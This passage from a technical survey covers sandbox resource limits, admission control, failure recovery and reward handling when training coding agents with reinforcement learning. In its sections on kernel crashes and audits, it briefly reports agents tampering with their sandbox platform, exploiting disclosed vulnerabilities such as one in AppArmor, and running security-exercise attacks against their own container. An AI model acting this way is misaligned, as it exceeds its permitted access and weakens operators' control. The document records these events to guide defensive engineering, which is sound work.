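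The error message doesn't identify the run that filled the cluster, so NVIDIA advises labelling every sandbox with a team, a user and a workload. DeepSeek gives each project a quota. A project can pass part of its quota to subprojects, and no subproject can exceed its parent's limits.

Requests can also be too small. NVIDIA's request of 512 MiB per sandbox is below the median use, so the memory requests of 256 sandboxes would fit on a 128 GiB host, but the sandboxes would typically need 256 to 512 GB. Their processor requests total 128 processors, which might stop the scheduler before it places all 256. But a platform that relies on small requests should also check how much memory its hosts are using.

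### An example with 200 sandboxes

The risk of overcommitting depends mostly on whether the sandboxes peak in memory use independently. Suppose a host has 128 GB of memory and runs coding agents like the heaviest that Zheng and colleagues measured. Each sandbox uses 0.185 GB between commands and 4 GB at its peak, which it reaches 2 percent of the time. If the operator reserves 4 GB for each sandbox, the host can run 32.

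Suppose the operator places 200 sandboxes on the machine, so their limits total 800 GB. Between commands, the sandboxes use 37 GB in total, which leaves 91 GB free. Each sandbox uses another 3.815 GB at its peak, so 23 can peak at the same time, but a 24th would exhaust the memory.

If the peaks are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of an overload at any moment is

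P(overload) = Σ C(200, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 24 to 200,

where p is the chance that a given sandbox is at its peak. With p = 0.02, the host would be overloaded for about one second in 9,000 years.

The assumption of independence does not hold for a training batch, because its sandboxes start together and many may reach their test runs at about the same time. The table shows what happens when p rises during such a phase.

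| Chance that a sandbox is at its peak | Expected number of peaks | Average memory demand | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 4 | 52 GB | About 4 in a trillion |
| 10 percent | 20 | 113 GB | About 20 percent |
| 20 percent | 40 | 190 GB | About 99.9 percent |

At 10 percent, average demand still fits on the host, but ordinary variation overloads it about a fifth of the time. An operator who looks only at average memory use would miss this risk.

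The peak size in the example is pessimistic because it assumes that every task is as heavy as the medical imaging task described earlier. If peaks reached only 2 GB, the host could handle 50 at once, and a batch with 40 simultaneous peaks would usually fit. The production trace in *VenusRL* also suggests that peaks seldom coincide. However, one system's trace does not rule out a batch of similar tasks that all start their tests together.

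Zhang and colleagues created that situation deliberately. They submitted a burst of different tasks, then a burst of identical tasks whose peaks would coincide. Without any control, many of the identical tasks failed because they ran out of memory. The mixed tasks ran well under light load but also began to fail as the burst grew. With the group's controller, TenonAgent, every task succeeded, even when the tasks' separate peaks added up to 8.6 times the host's memory, compared with 6.25 times in the example.

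### Admission of single actions

TenonAgent applies its admission check to each action instead of only to each new sandbox. Before an action starts, the controller predicts its average and peak memory use and charges it an amount between the two:

charge = (1 − α) · predicted average + α · predicted peak.

Here α is the total charge of the actions already running, divided by a fixed budget, and it cannot exceed 1. With a budget of 6 GB and 3 GB already charged, α is 0.5. An action with a predicted average of 0.4 GB and a predicted peak of 1.2 GB is then charged 0.8 GB. When little of the budget is in use, the controller charges each action close to its average, which relies on peaks not coinciding. As the budget fills, the charge moves closer to the peak.

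Light and heavy actions wait in separate queues. Light ones normally go first, because otherwise one heavy action could block many light ones that would fit. So that heavy actions don't wait forever, the oldest one gradually builds up a share of the budget that light actions can't use. If memory still runs low, the controller lets at most one sandbox with growing memory use run at a time.

TenonAgent helps more when memory is scarce. On a machine with four processors and 8 GB, a batch of reinforcement learning rollouts took 11.8 minutes with TenonAgent and 28.2 without control. With eight processors and 16 GB, the times were 9.3 and 9.6 minutes. Shutting down idle sandboxes too readily can also slow a batch. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged the range in which the controller does this to 20 to 25 percent of memory, it destroyed many sandboxes that it soon had to rebuild, and the batch took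 more than 33 minutes. All these tests used bursts of submissions lasting ten seconds, so they don't show how the system would handle a heavy load that continues for days.

### How DeepSeek chooses a machine

DeepSeek's first defence against overload is to spread new sandboxes across its machines. For each sandbox, a placement program excludes machines that are unhealthy or lack the required hardware, picks a few of the others at random, and puts the sandbox on the least loaded of these.

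Choosing the least loaded machine in the whole cluster could overload it, because the program's load figures are always slightly out of date. The platform can create more than 5,000 sandboxes per second. If the figures were one second old and every sandbox went to the machine that looked emptiest, that machine would receive all 5,000. Random sampling avoids this without coordination, which is useful because several copies of the placement program run independently (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). Each copy adds its own recent placements to its load figures, but the other copies' placements appear only in the next measurements.

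The placement program can be wrong, so the chosen machine makes the final check. If its current load is above a warning threshold, it rejects the sandbox, and the placement program tries another machine. When DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80 percent utilised, the platform also sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines, but only those whose images are already stored in the cloud.

These checks happen when a sandbox starts, but a sandbox that needs little memory then may need several gigabytes ten minutes later. Liu and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own system. It has an optional monitor that stops admitting sandboxes when memory use reaches 85 percent and resumes when use falls below 75 percent, but pausing admission does not free memory that running sandboxes already hold. By default, the monitor checks every 15 seconds, so a burst of memory use lasting one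 or two seconds can exhaust the memory between checks.

Liu and colleagues saw no new out-of-memory kills in a ten-minute sample with more than 200 rollouts, but ten minutes is too short to rule out a rare overload. An overload would be especially harmful in their setup because the sandboxes run on the same machine as the training program. If the whole machine ran out of memory, the kernel could kill the training program.

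### Worker virtual machines and shards

DeepSeek's platform also limits how far a failure can spread by running its containers inside large virtual machines, called worker VMs. It ties each worker VM to a NUMA domain, a group of processor cores and the memory closest to them. Containers in a worker VM can use only that VM's cores and memory. If they exhaust its memory or crash its kernel, containers in the other worker VMs keep running.

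The division also improves performance. When thousands of containers share one kernel, they often wait for each other to finish using its internal data structures. With worker VMs tied to NUMA domains, a machine could run more than 2,500 containers before they slowed measurably, up from roughly 1,000.

The disadvantage is that one worker VM can't use another's spare memory, so smaller VMs contain failures better but need more spare memory to prevent them. Suppose the operator in the earlier example divides the 128 GB host into four VMs with 32 GB and 50 sandboxes each. Each VM has room for only five simultaneous peaks. Even if each sandbox peaks independently and 2 percent of the time, each VM would be overloaded for about 41 seconds a day, compared with one second in 9,000 years for the undivided host. DeepSeek's worker VMs are much larger (512 GB in its test cluster), which makes the effect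 weaker.

DeepSeek divides its cluster into shards, which it calls scale units, and assigns different experiments to different shards, so a task that uses a lot of memory can't take it from an unrelated experiment. Within a shard, the platform can also keep different users' sandboxes apart, but fewer then fit on each machine. The shards are not fully independent because they share one storage system.

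### A search that crashed a kernel

All the defences so far deal with sandboxes that use too many resources, but the `grep` search described earlier, which crashed a kernel at DeepSeek, needed very few. The file `/proc/kpagecgroup`, which links each page of memory to the cgroup charged for it, triggered the bug.

A lower memory limit or processor quota would not have prevented the crash, because the search didn't need to exceed either. Nor would an admission check, since the crash could have happened on a machine that wasn't busy. In a second case, an agent working on a security task was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine, but it ran the attack commands in its own container and crashed the kernel there.

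If a container crashes the kernel of its worker VM, all the rollouts in that VM end, and there may be hundreds of them, whereas a microVM that crashes its kernel ends only its own rollout.

An operator could use DeepSeek's file access controls to block the file that caused the first crash, but only after learning that the file is dangerous. Huang and colleagues say that these controls are not a general defence against kernel bugs. The controls can also have bugs themselves. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents exploited recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including one in AppArmor, the Linux component that enforces DeepSeek's file restrictions.

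### Priority classes

A busy host slows its sandboxes even when nothing crashes. Most tasks can tolerate this, but some, such as games in which the agent has a fixed time for each move, have strict time limits. DeepSeek therefore has a latency-sensitive class for these tasks and a best-effort class for the rest. Best-effort tasks run under Linux's `SCHED_IDLE` policy, which makes them give up the processor whenever a latency-sensitive task needs it.

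Huang and colleagues tested this with a chess program while best-effort tasks used half of the machine's capacity. Without any protection, each step took 45.2 percent longer than on a machine without them. The `SCHED_IDLE` policy alone improved the times by at most 3.4 percent, because each physical core runs two hardware threads that share most of its circuits. A best-effort task on one thread slows the chess program on the other, even though they never compete for the same thread.

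A second Linux feature, core scheduling, keeps unrelated best-effort tasks off the core's other thread while a latency-sensitive task runs. With both measures, each step took 17.3 percent longer. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining delay to lower clock speeds on a busy processor and to competition for cache and memory bandwidth. They consider the delay tolerable, and it may be for chess. But if a task's reward depends on how fast a program runs, a 17 percent error could be larger than the improvement the agent is trying to measure.

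### TideSand and accurate measurements

Li and colleagues designed the TideSand system for tasks of that kind. Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a program and tests a new version that should run on ten cores, but other sandboxes leave it only six. The test takes longer, and the agent may discard a version that was actually faster. Because the command finished without an error, the agent can't tell from its output that the measurement was wrong.

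Li and colleagues want to protect what they call tool-call fidelity. A tool call has high fidelity if its result and running time match those on a host that reserves the sandbox's full resources. In their tests, a call counted as faithful if it took less than 10 percent longer than the slowest of five such reference runs.

TideSand's main method is to delay a command until the host has enough capacity, instead of letting it run slowly. A small program between the agent and the model holds back the response that contains the tool call. To the agent, this looks like a slow model response, and the delay does not count toward the measured running time. Simple actions such as reading a file pass without a check.

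For heavier commands, TideSand predicts processor use from the largest peak in the sandbox's last three heavy calls. If the prediction is at least half of the sandbox's limit, TideSand reserves the whole limit. It lets a command start only if measured use, the cores that recently started commands have reserved but not yet used, and the new reservation add up to no more than 70 percent of the host's cores. On a 50-core host, the ceiling is 35 cores. If 24 cores are in use and recent commands have reserved another five they aren't using yet, a command that needs eight has to wait, but one that needs four can start. TideSand makes a similar check for memory bandwidth, with a ceiling of 80 percent.

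Memory needs a different method, because delaying a command doesn't free the memory other sandboxes hold. When memory use passes 90 percent, TideSand selects sandboxes that are waiting for the model, starting with the largest, and requests that the kernel move 80 percent of their memory to disk. When the model's next tool call reaches one of these sandboxes, TideSand requests the data back from disk before letting the call run. The aim is to have the memory back in place when the command needs it, so the command doesn't lose time to disk reads.

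Predictions are sometimes wrong, so TideSand can also undo a command. It saves the state of selected sandboxes while the model is generating a response. If processor use or memory traffic stays above 85 percent of capacity for three seconds, TideSand looks at the commands running in saved sandboxes and stops those that most exceeded their reservations. It then restores their sandboxes and runs the commands again later. Rollbacks affected at most 0.44 percent of tool calls in the tests. A rollback restores only the sandbox, so a command that had already sent data to an outside server would send it again.

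Li and colleagues tested TideSand on three sets of tasks with two models. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a host that reserved every sandbox's full limits, with similar fidelity. Strict reservation is slow because it leaves much of the machine idle. In the runs of Terminal-Bench Science, a set of data-analysis and simulation tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, strict reservation kept the processors only 23 percent busy for six hours and never used more than a fifth of the memory. A policy that admitted sandboxes whenever measured use was below 80 percent started them all within an hour, but the processors were then fully occupied for the next hour. TideSand kept processor use below 80 percent.

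The effect on rewards was largest in AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents make numerical programs faster. Li and colleagues scored the same finished solutions to 32 tasks under different policies. On average, scores were 77 percent higher under ordinary overcommit than under strict reservation, and 4 percent lower under TideSand. The claim that TideSand reduces evaluation error by a factor of 19 is based on these figures. Contention can raise scores because they depend on running times. If a score compares the running times of the original and improved programs, for example, it rises when other sandboxes slow the original more.

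The factor of 19 is a rough estimate. Under overcommit, the changes had a standard deviation of 278 percent across only 32 tasks, so their average of 77 percent is very uncertain. Positive and negative changes also partly cancel in an average. The standard deviation is better evidence, and it fell by a similar factor, to 14 percent with TideSand. A second run with strict reservation had a standard deviation of 5 percent, so TideSand came close to the normal variation between runs but did not match it.

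The tests have several limitations. Li and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions, which ran the commands again but did not let the agent react if the results differed from the recording. They used one type of host, with 64 cores and no GPUs, and measured fidelity only for tool calls that normally take at least a second. TideSand limits total memory traffic but can't guarantee each sandbox a share of the memory bandwidth, because Li and colleagues found no suitable method.

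Delaying commands can also cause problems in training that these tests didn't measure. If a rollout's time limit includes waiting time, an agent on a busy host gets less time to work than one on a quiet host. A platform that delays commands should therefore exclude waiting time from the limit.

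## Detecting exhaustion and recovering the rollout

Even with limits and admission checks, some commands stall or die. The operator then has to find out which resource ran out and how much of the rollout is still usable. Linux's counters for each cgroup help with this, as do the platform's exit codes and connection errors.

### What each signal shows

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
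|---|---|---|
| `memory.peak` | Highest memory use since the sandbox started | When the peak occurred and which command caused it |
| `memory.events` | How often memory use reached the hard limit, and how many processes the kernel killed | Which processes died |
| `throttled_usec` | Time that processes waited for their processor quota | Delays caused by busy neighbours |
| Pressure figures | Time that processes lost because a resource was short | Which command caused the shortage |
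| Exit status 137 | A forced kill | Whether the kernel, a timeout or the agent did it |
| Disk and inode levels | How full the file system is | Which sandbox filled it |
| Lost connection | The sandbox, its host or the network failed | The reason |

A memory peak near the limit is ambiguous because the peak includes cached file data. The file `memory.stat` lists process memory and cached data separately. The peak also can't show how much memory a killed command needed. In a sandbox with a 4 GB limit, a command that needed 5 GB and one that needed 50 GB both leave a peak of about 4 GB.

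Two of the kill counters help locate a memory shortage. The Linux kernel documentation's *cgroup v2* defines `oom` as the number of times a cgroup reached its own limit and an allocation was about to fail, and `oom_kill` as the number of processes in the cgroup killed by any out-of-memory killer. If `oom_kill` rises while `oom` stays at zero, the shortage was probably outside the sandbox, for example on an overcommitted host.

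The throttling figure in `cpu.stat` covers only the cgroup's own quota. If the platform sets the quota on a parent cgroup, the figure can stay at zero even when throttling slows commands down. `cpu.stat.local` includes inherited throttling.

Exit status 137 is 128 plus 9, the number of Linux's kill signal, so a timeout that kills a process can produce it too. The status can also get lost. In `pytest | tail`, bash normally returns the status of `tail`, even if the kernel killed `pytest`. An early version of Amazon's sandbox daemon could report a failed command as successful if the message containing the exit status arrived in two pieces. Yan and colleagues could not tell from their records how often this happened.

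### Two test runs that stop early

If an agent runs a large test suite and the output breaks off, the kernel may have killed one process or the whole sandbox, and the agent may see little difference between the two.

If the kernel killed only a child process, the command returns normally with status 137, and the error output usually contains the word "Killed". The counters are still readable and show at least one kill and a peak near the limit. In its diagnostic table, NVIDIA classifies this sandbox as safe to keep using and recommends retrying with a smaller step. The agent should not rely on the printed test results, because the output is probably incomplete.

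If the kernel killed the whole group, the group's counters are gone and the next request can't reach the sandbox. NVIDIA's software then checks the sandbox's status for up to five seconds and raises an error that includes the recorded reason. If the reason is `OOMKilled`, that confirms a memory kill. Otherwise, the host may have failed or the sandbox may have reached its maximum lifetime. Whatever the cause, the platform has to create a new sandbox or end the rollout.

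A memory shortage can also cause a timeout error instead of an out-of-memory error. A sandbox that keeps reaching its memory limit may spend so long reclaiming memory that a command times out before the kernel kills any process. A high `max` count in `memory.events` is a sign of this.

An agent that sees only an error message can misjudge its cause. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected an out-of-memory error into a coding rollout. The model treated the error as part of the task and started fixing a memory problem that did not exist, so it missed the actual bug. The harness should therefore label platform failures as such when it can identify them.

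Counting kills across a run helps operators choose a remedy. According to NVIDIA, kills concentrated in a few tasks suggest runaway code or too many parallel workers, while kills spread evenly suggest that the limit is too low. NVIDIA also recommends saving the counters at the end of each rollout. Operators can't collect them from sandboxes that died, so limits based only on the saved peaks would not account for the worst cases.

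### Why averages miss short peaks

In the imaging task described earlier, memory use rose from a baseline of about 230 MB to 4,060 MB and fell back within seconds. If the peak lasted 1.5 seconds, average memory use over the minute containing it would be about 326 MB. A monitor that read the current value every 15 seconds would have a 10 percent chance of catching the peak.

The kernel updates `memory.peak` itself, so the figure doesn't depend on sampling. A monitoring program can reset it between commands to get a separate peak for each one. A program inside one of NVIDIA's sandboxes can't do this reset, because the sandboxes mount the counters read-only, but a program on the host could.

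Averaged pressure figures can also hide short stalls. *PSI* (Weiner, 2018) distinguishes time in which some processes are stalled from time in which all active ones are. Linux reports both as averages over 10, 60 and 300 seconds, and a complete stall of one second raises the 300-second average by only about 0.3 percentage points. To catch short stalls, Linux also reports the total stalled time in microseconds and can alert a program when stalls exceed a threshold, such as 100 milliseconds within half a second.

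Zheng and colleagues object that pressure figures cover a whole container and can't be assigned to one tool call. Reading the total before and after each command would largely solve this, unless background processes are running. But pressure measures only lost time. A burst that stays within the memory limit may cause no stall, so the operator also needs the memory peak to see how close the burst came to the limit.

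### The Avalon-M1 audits

Some faults show up only when someone compares many rollouts. The KAT-Coder team, for example, blamed its learning algorithm until an audit revealed the sandbox failures. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes regular audits at General Reasoning, a company that trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments.

Every one to three days, the team examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. It extracted every tool result and error, along with the reason each session ended. It then counted the sessions lost to exceptions and looked for impossible records, such as a session with two endings. It also searched for commands associated with cheating and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

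The audits led to 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. In 49 repositories, the fixes addressed failures that ended whole sessions. These included out-of-memory kills, stalled servers, large transfers and limits in the platform's software. The count of 49 therefore includes failures other than resource exhaustion, and it doesn't measure how many sessions were lost. Such failures were damaging because all the agents in a team shared one sandbox, and episodes could last more than five hours.

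In 25 environments, some agents tampered with the platform by moving system libraries or by trying to stop or inspect the processes that kept their sandbox working. One security exercise accounted for 23 such sessions out of 146. These actions ended the agents' own sessions, and the team found no case in which an agent obtained credentials.

This tampering and an out-of-memory kill can both cut the connection, so a lost connection isn't enough to tell them apart. General Reasoning logs every tool call outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter the record. The kernel's counters are also safer to read from the host, because an agent with root access can replace the programs that read them inside the sandbox. The first warning in the ROME case also came from outside the sandbox, from a firewall.

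### Retrying a command or replacing a worker

If the sandbox survives, the agent should check what the killed command left behind before retrying with a smaller workload, since a package may be half installed. An automatic retry skips that check, so Amazon's system sends each command only once. Yan and colleagues note that safe retries would require the daemon to recognise duplicate requests.

Replacing a sandbox is easy when it holds no unfinished work. Amazon repeats a grading after a recognised infrastructure failure, which is possible because the agent's patch is stored outside the sandbox. It also retires a reused grading sandbox if its verdict contradicts an earlier one. Before each reuse, the daemon checks the sandbox for leftovers from earlier use. On the task collection SWE-bench Verified, only 8 of 64,199 checks led to a new sandbox, but on SWE-Gym 23.7 percent did, often because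 tests had rebuilt files.

A replacement sandbox is not always available. In one of Amazon's production campaigns, only 69.5 percent of recorded attempts to start a rollout obtained a sandbox, with each retry counted as a new attempt. Most of the failed attempts came from 12 of the 39 runs, when the service that approves new sandboxes was failing. In the other 27 runs, 99.7 percent of attempts succeeded. Retrying all failed requests at once would further overload that service, so Amazon's current system spaces out its retries.

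The programs that generate the agent's actions can fail too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection retries rollouts interrupted by such a failure, on another machine if necessary. If the training program itself fails, the whole job restarts from a checkpoint. Such failures made up about 16 percent of all failures in one large run, and each set training back by at most two steps.

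### Why the conversation and the machine must match

A snapshot can recover an unfinished rollout only if its parts, such as the conversation and the disk, were saved at the same moment. If the conversation includes a successful package installation but the disk was saved before it, the agent's next test fails with an import error that nothing in the conversation explains. If the disk was saved after the conversation, it may already contain a patch that the conversation doesn't show, and the agent may apply that patch again.

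Zhou and colleagues define a consistent recovery point after action *k* as

P(k) = (L(k), F(k), R(k)),

where L is the logged conversation, F the files and R the state of the running processes. Common tools save only part of this. Git restores committed source code but not installed packages or a running database. A copy of the writable layer preserves files but no processes. CRIU, a Linux program that saves and restores running processes, does not save the container's files. *DeltaBox* (2026) criticises two popular coding harnesses for resetting only the repository, which loses, for example, the state of a debugging session.

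*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) combines CRIU with a copy of the container's file changes to train agents that operate graphical programs. Its snapshots include the browser's memory, but restoring one closes open network connections. Tests compare what the agent would see before and after a restore, so they don't prove that the two states are identical.

Some designs avoid saving processes. TenonAgent shuts down idle sandboxes and later rebuilds them from their image and saved folders. For this to work, Zhang and colleagues require every action to run as a new process and the conversation to stay outside the sandbox.

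DeepSeek had the reverse problem. When another job took over the GPUs, the harness stopped along with the training job, but the sandbox survived. The platform then replayed a log of commands, using recorded results for those already completed so that nothing ran twice. Huang and colleagues have since moved the harness out of the GPU job. When the training job resumes, it now reconnects to the rollout with the conversation and machine intact, so it needs no replay.

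### How Belayer takes and restores snapshots

Zhou and colleagues' system, Belayer, takes snapshots while the model generates its next response, when the agent has no command running. It freezes the container, copies the writable layer and saves the processes with CRIU. Belayer restores from the previous snapshot until both parts of the new one are complete.

After a failure, Belayer creates a new container from the original image, restores the files and then the processes, and reloads the matching conversation. The model generates new actions from there. Belayer doesn't replay the lost ones, because their effects may depend on things that have changed, such as the time.

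A snapshot delays the rollout only if it takes longer than the model's response. Belayer therefore compares the expected benefit B with the expected delay O:

B = p · C

O = ∫₀ᶜ [1 − q(x; u)] du, with the upper limit c.

Here p is the chance that the next step fails, C is the time needed to regenerate the work since the last snapshot, and c is the time a snapshot takes. The function q(x; u) is the chance that a response that has already lasted x seconds will last at least u more seconds. Belayer takes the snapshot if B is at least O.

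Suppose that one step in a hundred fails and 300 seconds of work are unprotected, so B is 3 seconds. A snapshot takes 4 seconds, and the response has an 80 percent chance of lasting that long and a 20 percent chance of ending immediately. O is then 0.8 seconds, which is less than B, so the snapshot is worthwhile. With only 60 seconds of unprotected work, B would be 0.6 seconds, and Belayer would wait.

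Zhou and colleagues killed containers with a probability of 1 percent per step. Restarting failed rollouts from the beginning increased total rollout time by 48.7 percent on average, while using Belayer increased it by 1.5 percent. They also compared Belayer's rule with fixed schedules. The table shows how much longer 128 rollouts took than they did without failures or snapshots.

| When the system took snapshots | Hard disk | Solid-state drive |
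|---|---|---|
| After every action | 276.7 percent | 12.5 percent |
| After every third action | 44.4 percent | 6.3 percent |
| By Belayer's rule | 21.6 percent | 2.1 percent |

The two setups also used different container storage drivers, so disk speed alone may not explain the gap. The caption of these results begins with "REDO", which suggests they may be provisional.

In a separate test of correctness, 593 kills interrupted running sequences of actions. Every sequence still ended with the same files and process state as an undisturbed run, 530 after resuming from a snapshot and 63 after starting over. This is good evidence that the procedure works, but the sequences were artificial, with six actions and 16 MiB of test data in memory. Real sandboxes can hold gigabytes of data and run many more processes. Belayer also cannot undo changes outside the container, and it does not support virtual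 machines.

Belayer keeps a standby copy of the program that runs the model, and the two copies share the model's weights in GPU memory. When the program crashed, the standby took over in about one second, while a fresh start took tens of seconds.

### When restarting costs more than it saves

Starting over is reasonable for short rollouts with rare failures. If each step fails independently with probability p, and each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the average number of steps needed to finish a rollout of n steps is

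(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (p · (1 − p)ⁿ).

If each step has a 1 percent chance of failing and a failure restarts the rollout from the beginning, a 20-step rollout takes about 22 steps on average, but a 200-step rollout takes about 646. If only one step in 10,000 fails, the 200-step rollout takes about 202. At that rate, a snapshot that protects 300 seconds of work saves time on average only if it delays the rollout by less than 0.03 seconds.

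The average understates the delay when other rollouts have to wait. Belayer's coding rollouts had at most 20 rounds, so restarts should have increased the number of steps by only about 11 percent, yet total time rose by 48.7 percent. Zhou and colleagues explain that one failed rollout can delay the rest, and the effect was smaller in larger batches.

In synchronous training, dropping a rollout that fails late can waste less GPU time than restarting it. Suppose the last rollout in a batch fails after 25 minutes, and 64 GPUs wait while it starts over. If the second attempt also takes 25 minutes, the wait uses about 27 GPU-hours for a single rollout.

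Restarting a rollout also adds start-up time. Zheng and colleagues found that preparing the container and starting the harness took 31 to 48 percent of total task time, mostly because of how their container software handled large images. Restarting is much faster on a platform that starts sandboxes in a few seconds.

Neither a restart nor a snapshot helps much if the agent's own command exhausted the machine. Belayer's tests used random kills, which are unlikely to recur at the same point. But if an agent runs out of memory by building too large a list, restoring a snapshot from just before the failure returns the model to the same conversation, where it may write the same command again. A snapshot can also restore a forgotten test server and the memory it was using. The platform should therefore limit the number of restores and add a note about the failure to the conversation. *Planarian*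 (2026) similarly gives the agent information about the restored state and the outcome of earlier attempts.

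## How a rollout that ran out of resources is scored

If the platform can't recover a rollout, the training program can score the attempt as a failure, impose a further penalty, quarantine it (leave it out of the training batch) or run it again. Evaluations involve the same choice, but a mistake there only changes a reported score, while a mistake in training changes which actions the model learns to repeat.

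### From reward to advantage

Many training programs compare several rollouts of the same task. Suppose each rollout gets a reward of 1 if it passes all tests and 0 if it doesn't. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the agent's actions in that rollout.

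If k of the n rollouts succeed, the average is k/n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n. As Pu and colleagues show, the advantages are then

success: √((n − k)/k)

failure: −√(k/(n − k)).

With four successes in eight rollouts, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. With one success in eight, the success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their scores are the same, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

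The advantage applies to everything the agent wrote during the rollout, so a negative advantage makes all of its commands less likely, including the sensible ones.

### One killed rollout in a group of eight

Suppose four of the eight rollouts are on course to succeed, but a neighbouring sandbox uses up the host's memory and the kernel kills one of the four. The table shows the advantages under different treatments of the killed rollout.

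| Treatment of the killed rollout | Killed rollout | Each remaining success | Each true failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No kill, for comparison | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Scored 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Scored 0, then removed from the update | None | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Removed before the averages | None | +1.15 | −0.87 |

Scoring the killed rollout 0 discourages correct work. The false failure also lowers the group's average, so among the other seven rollouts, the three successes look more unusual than they are and the true failures look less bad.

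Removing the rollout after computing the averages corrects only the first error, because the other seven keep their distorted values, which add up to +0.77 instead of zero. The program therefore has to remove the rollout first and then compute the average and standard deviation from the other seven.

False failures distort training most on easy tasks. If all eight rollouts in a group would have succeeded, the group should have no effect on training. But if the server kills one and the program scores it 0, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. In a group of 32, the size Pu and colleagues used for everyday app tasks, it would get −5.57. The average training reward in their main run eventually exceeded 0.99, so late in training a false failure would usually have occurred in a group where all the other rollouts succeeded.

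Such errors can be common. In the early audit at KAT-Coder, 16 percent of rollouts contained a sandbox fault. At that rate, if faults were independent, about three quarters of all groups of eight would include at least one affected rollout.

Some shortcuts for handling a missing reward also distort the advantages. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a model for chip design and GPU programming whose training an AI agent largely managed. When the system can't judge an answer, it records −1 as a marker. If the training program treated that marker as an ordinary reward, the killed rollout in the example would get an advantage of −1.89. Replacing the missing reward with the group's average would leave the average unchanged but make the rewards look less spread out, inflating the other advantages to +1.23 and −0.93. The program therefore excludes marked answers from the average, the standard deviation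 and the update.

Quarantine has a cost too, because it makes groups smaller. Pu and colleagues calculate the chance that a group contains both successes and failures as

P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance that one rollout succeeds. On a hard task with p = 0.05, losing one rollout from a group of eight reduces this chance from 34 to 30 percent. In a group of 32, it falls only from 81 to 80 percent. If the killed rollout was the only success, quarantine leaves a group of failures with nothing to learn from.

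### Scoring by cause

Pu and colleagues base the score on whether the agent or the server caused the failure. If the agent wrote an endless loop or used up its own memory allowance, the rollout scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. The program drops the rollout before scoring if the server caused the failure, such as when a worker process crashes or the kernel kills a worker because another rollout has taken the memory.

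Their evidence comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks. Before they stabilised the server, training runs levelled off at about 47 percent of tasks completed. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73 to 74 percent. No single training choice they tested had as large an effect; the largest was 17.4 points. But stabilising the server also involved memory caps for each worker, automatic repairs and better separation between rollouts, and Pu and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer false failures and how much from fewer lost rollouts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a reliable server helps, but weak evidence that the quarantine rule does.

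Pu and colleagues also acknowledge that the server uses a heuristic to decide whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a failure. An agent that runs arbitrary code can cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can, and they know of no exact way to tell which was responsible. If the server wrongly attributes a failure to the infrastructure, the program drops a real failure and the group looks better than it was. If it wrongly attributes a failure to the agent, a false failure stays in the group. They call this second error conservative, which is true of the measured success rate, but as the worked example shows, it can also train the model away from correct work.

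No count was kept of how many rollouts the program quarantined. The logs show that no rollout was lost while the model was generating text, but that doesn't cover failures in the environment. A proposed follow-up experiment would retrain the model with every quarantined rollout scored as a failure, which would put an upper bound on the effect of leaving those rollouts out.

The rule has another gap when an agent takes so much memory that the kernel kills another rollout's worker. The program quarantines that rollout, but the agent that took the memory can still earn full reward if it stays within its own allowance and finishes the task. Limiting each worker's memory reduces this risk but doesn't remove it on an overcommitted host.

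The system in *iCoder-27B* retries only after infrastructure errors on a fixed list, and it gives the −1 marker if the retry fails. Any other failure counts against the answer, so a model can't escape a bad score by producing an unfamiliar error. The list has to be chosen carefully, however. The paper includes simulation timeouts among the events that can prevent a verdict, and either a slow server or a faulty chip design could cause a timeout.

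A missing verdict must not count as a success either. Some chip-design tests in that project ended before completing their checks, and an early version of the scoring program counted them as passes because they had printed no failure message. The corrected version requires an explicit pass. The same rule prevents a test run from counting as a success if the kernel kills it before it can report a failed test.

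### Evaluations use a similar rule

Evaluators must also decide which failures to count against the agent. The research organisation Epoch AI states on the results page for one coding benchmark that agent timeouts count as failures, while errors by the model provider or the infrastructure don't affect the score. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding harnesses, the account used to pay for a model ran out of credit, and the software initially graded 72 consecutive runs as agent errors. The researchers relabelled them as infrastructure failures and reran them.

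*Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what influences model behaviour, shows how to check whether leaving out failed runs biases the results. About 6 percent of its runs failed. This would matter if some behaviours caused more failures than others, or if longer runs failed more often and also tended to have different outcomes. The researchers found that over 95 percent of the errors came from outside the evaluation environment, such as problems fetching an access key, and that the failures came in short periods when every new run failed. They concluded that most of the failed runs had probably stopped before the model produced any output.

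A training team could do a similar check by recording the time, task and last command of every quarantined rollout. Quarantines that affect many tasks at the same moment suggest a server fault. If quarantines keep following the same kind of command, the agent is a more likely cause.

No scoring rule can catch a fault that leaves the rollout looking normal. If a package server is down, for example, the agent may fail to install a library and submit a broken patch. The tests then run properly and return a score of 0. Huang and colleagues warn that service outages can corrupt rewards this way. DeepSeek therefore runs several copies of services such as package mirrors, and its network redirects traffic within seconds when one fails.

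### Running the attempt again

When the server caused the failure and the batch can be delayed, rerunning the rollout is statistically better than quarantining it, because a rerun restores the group to its full size.

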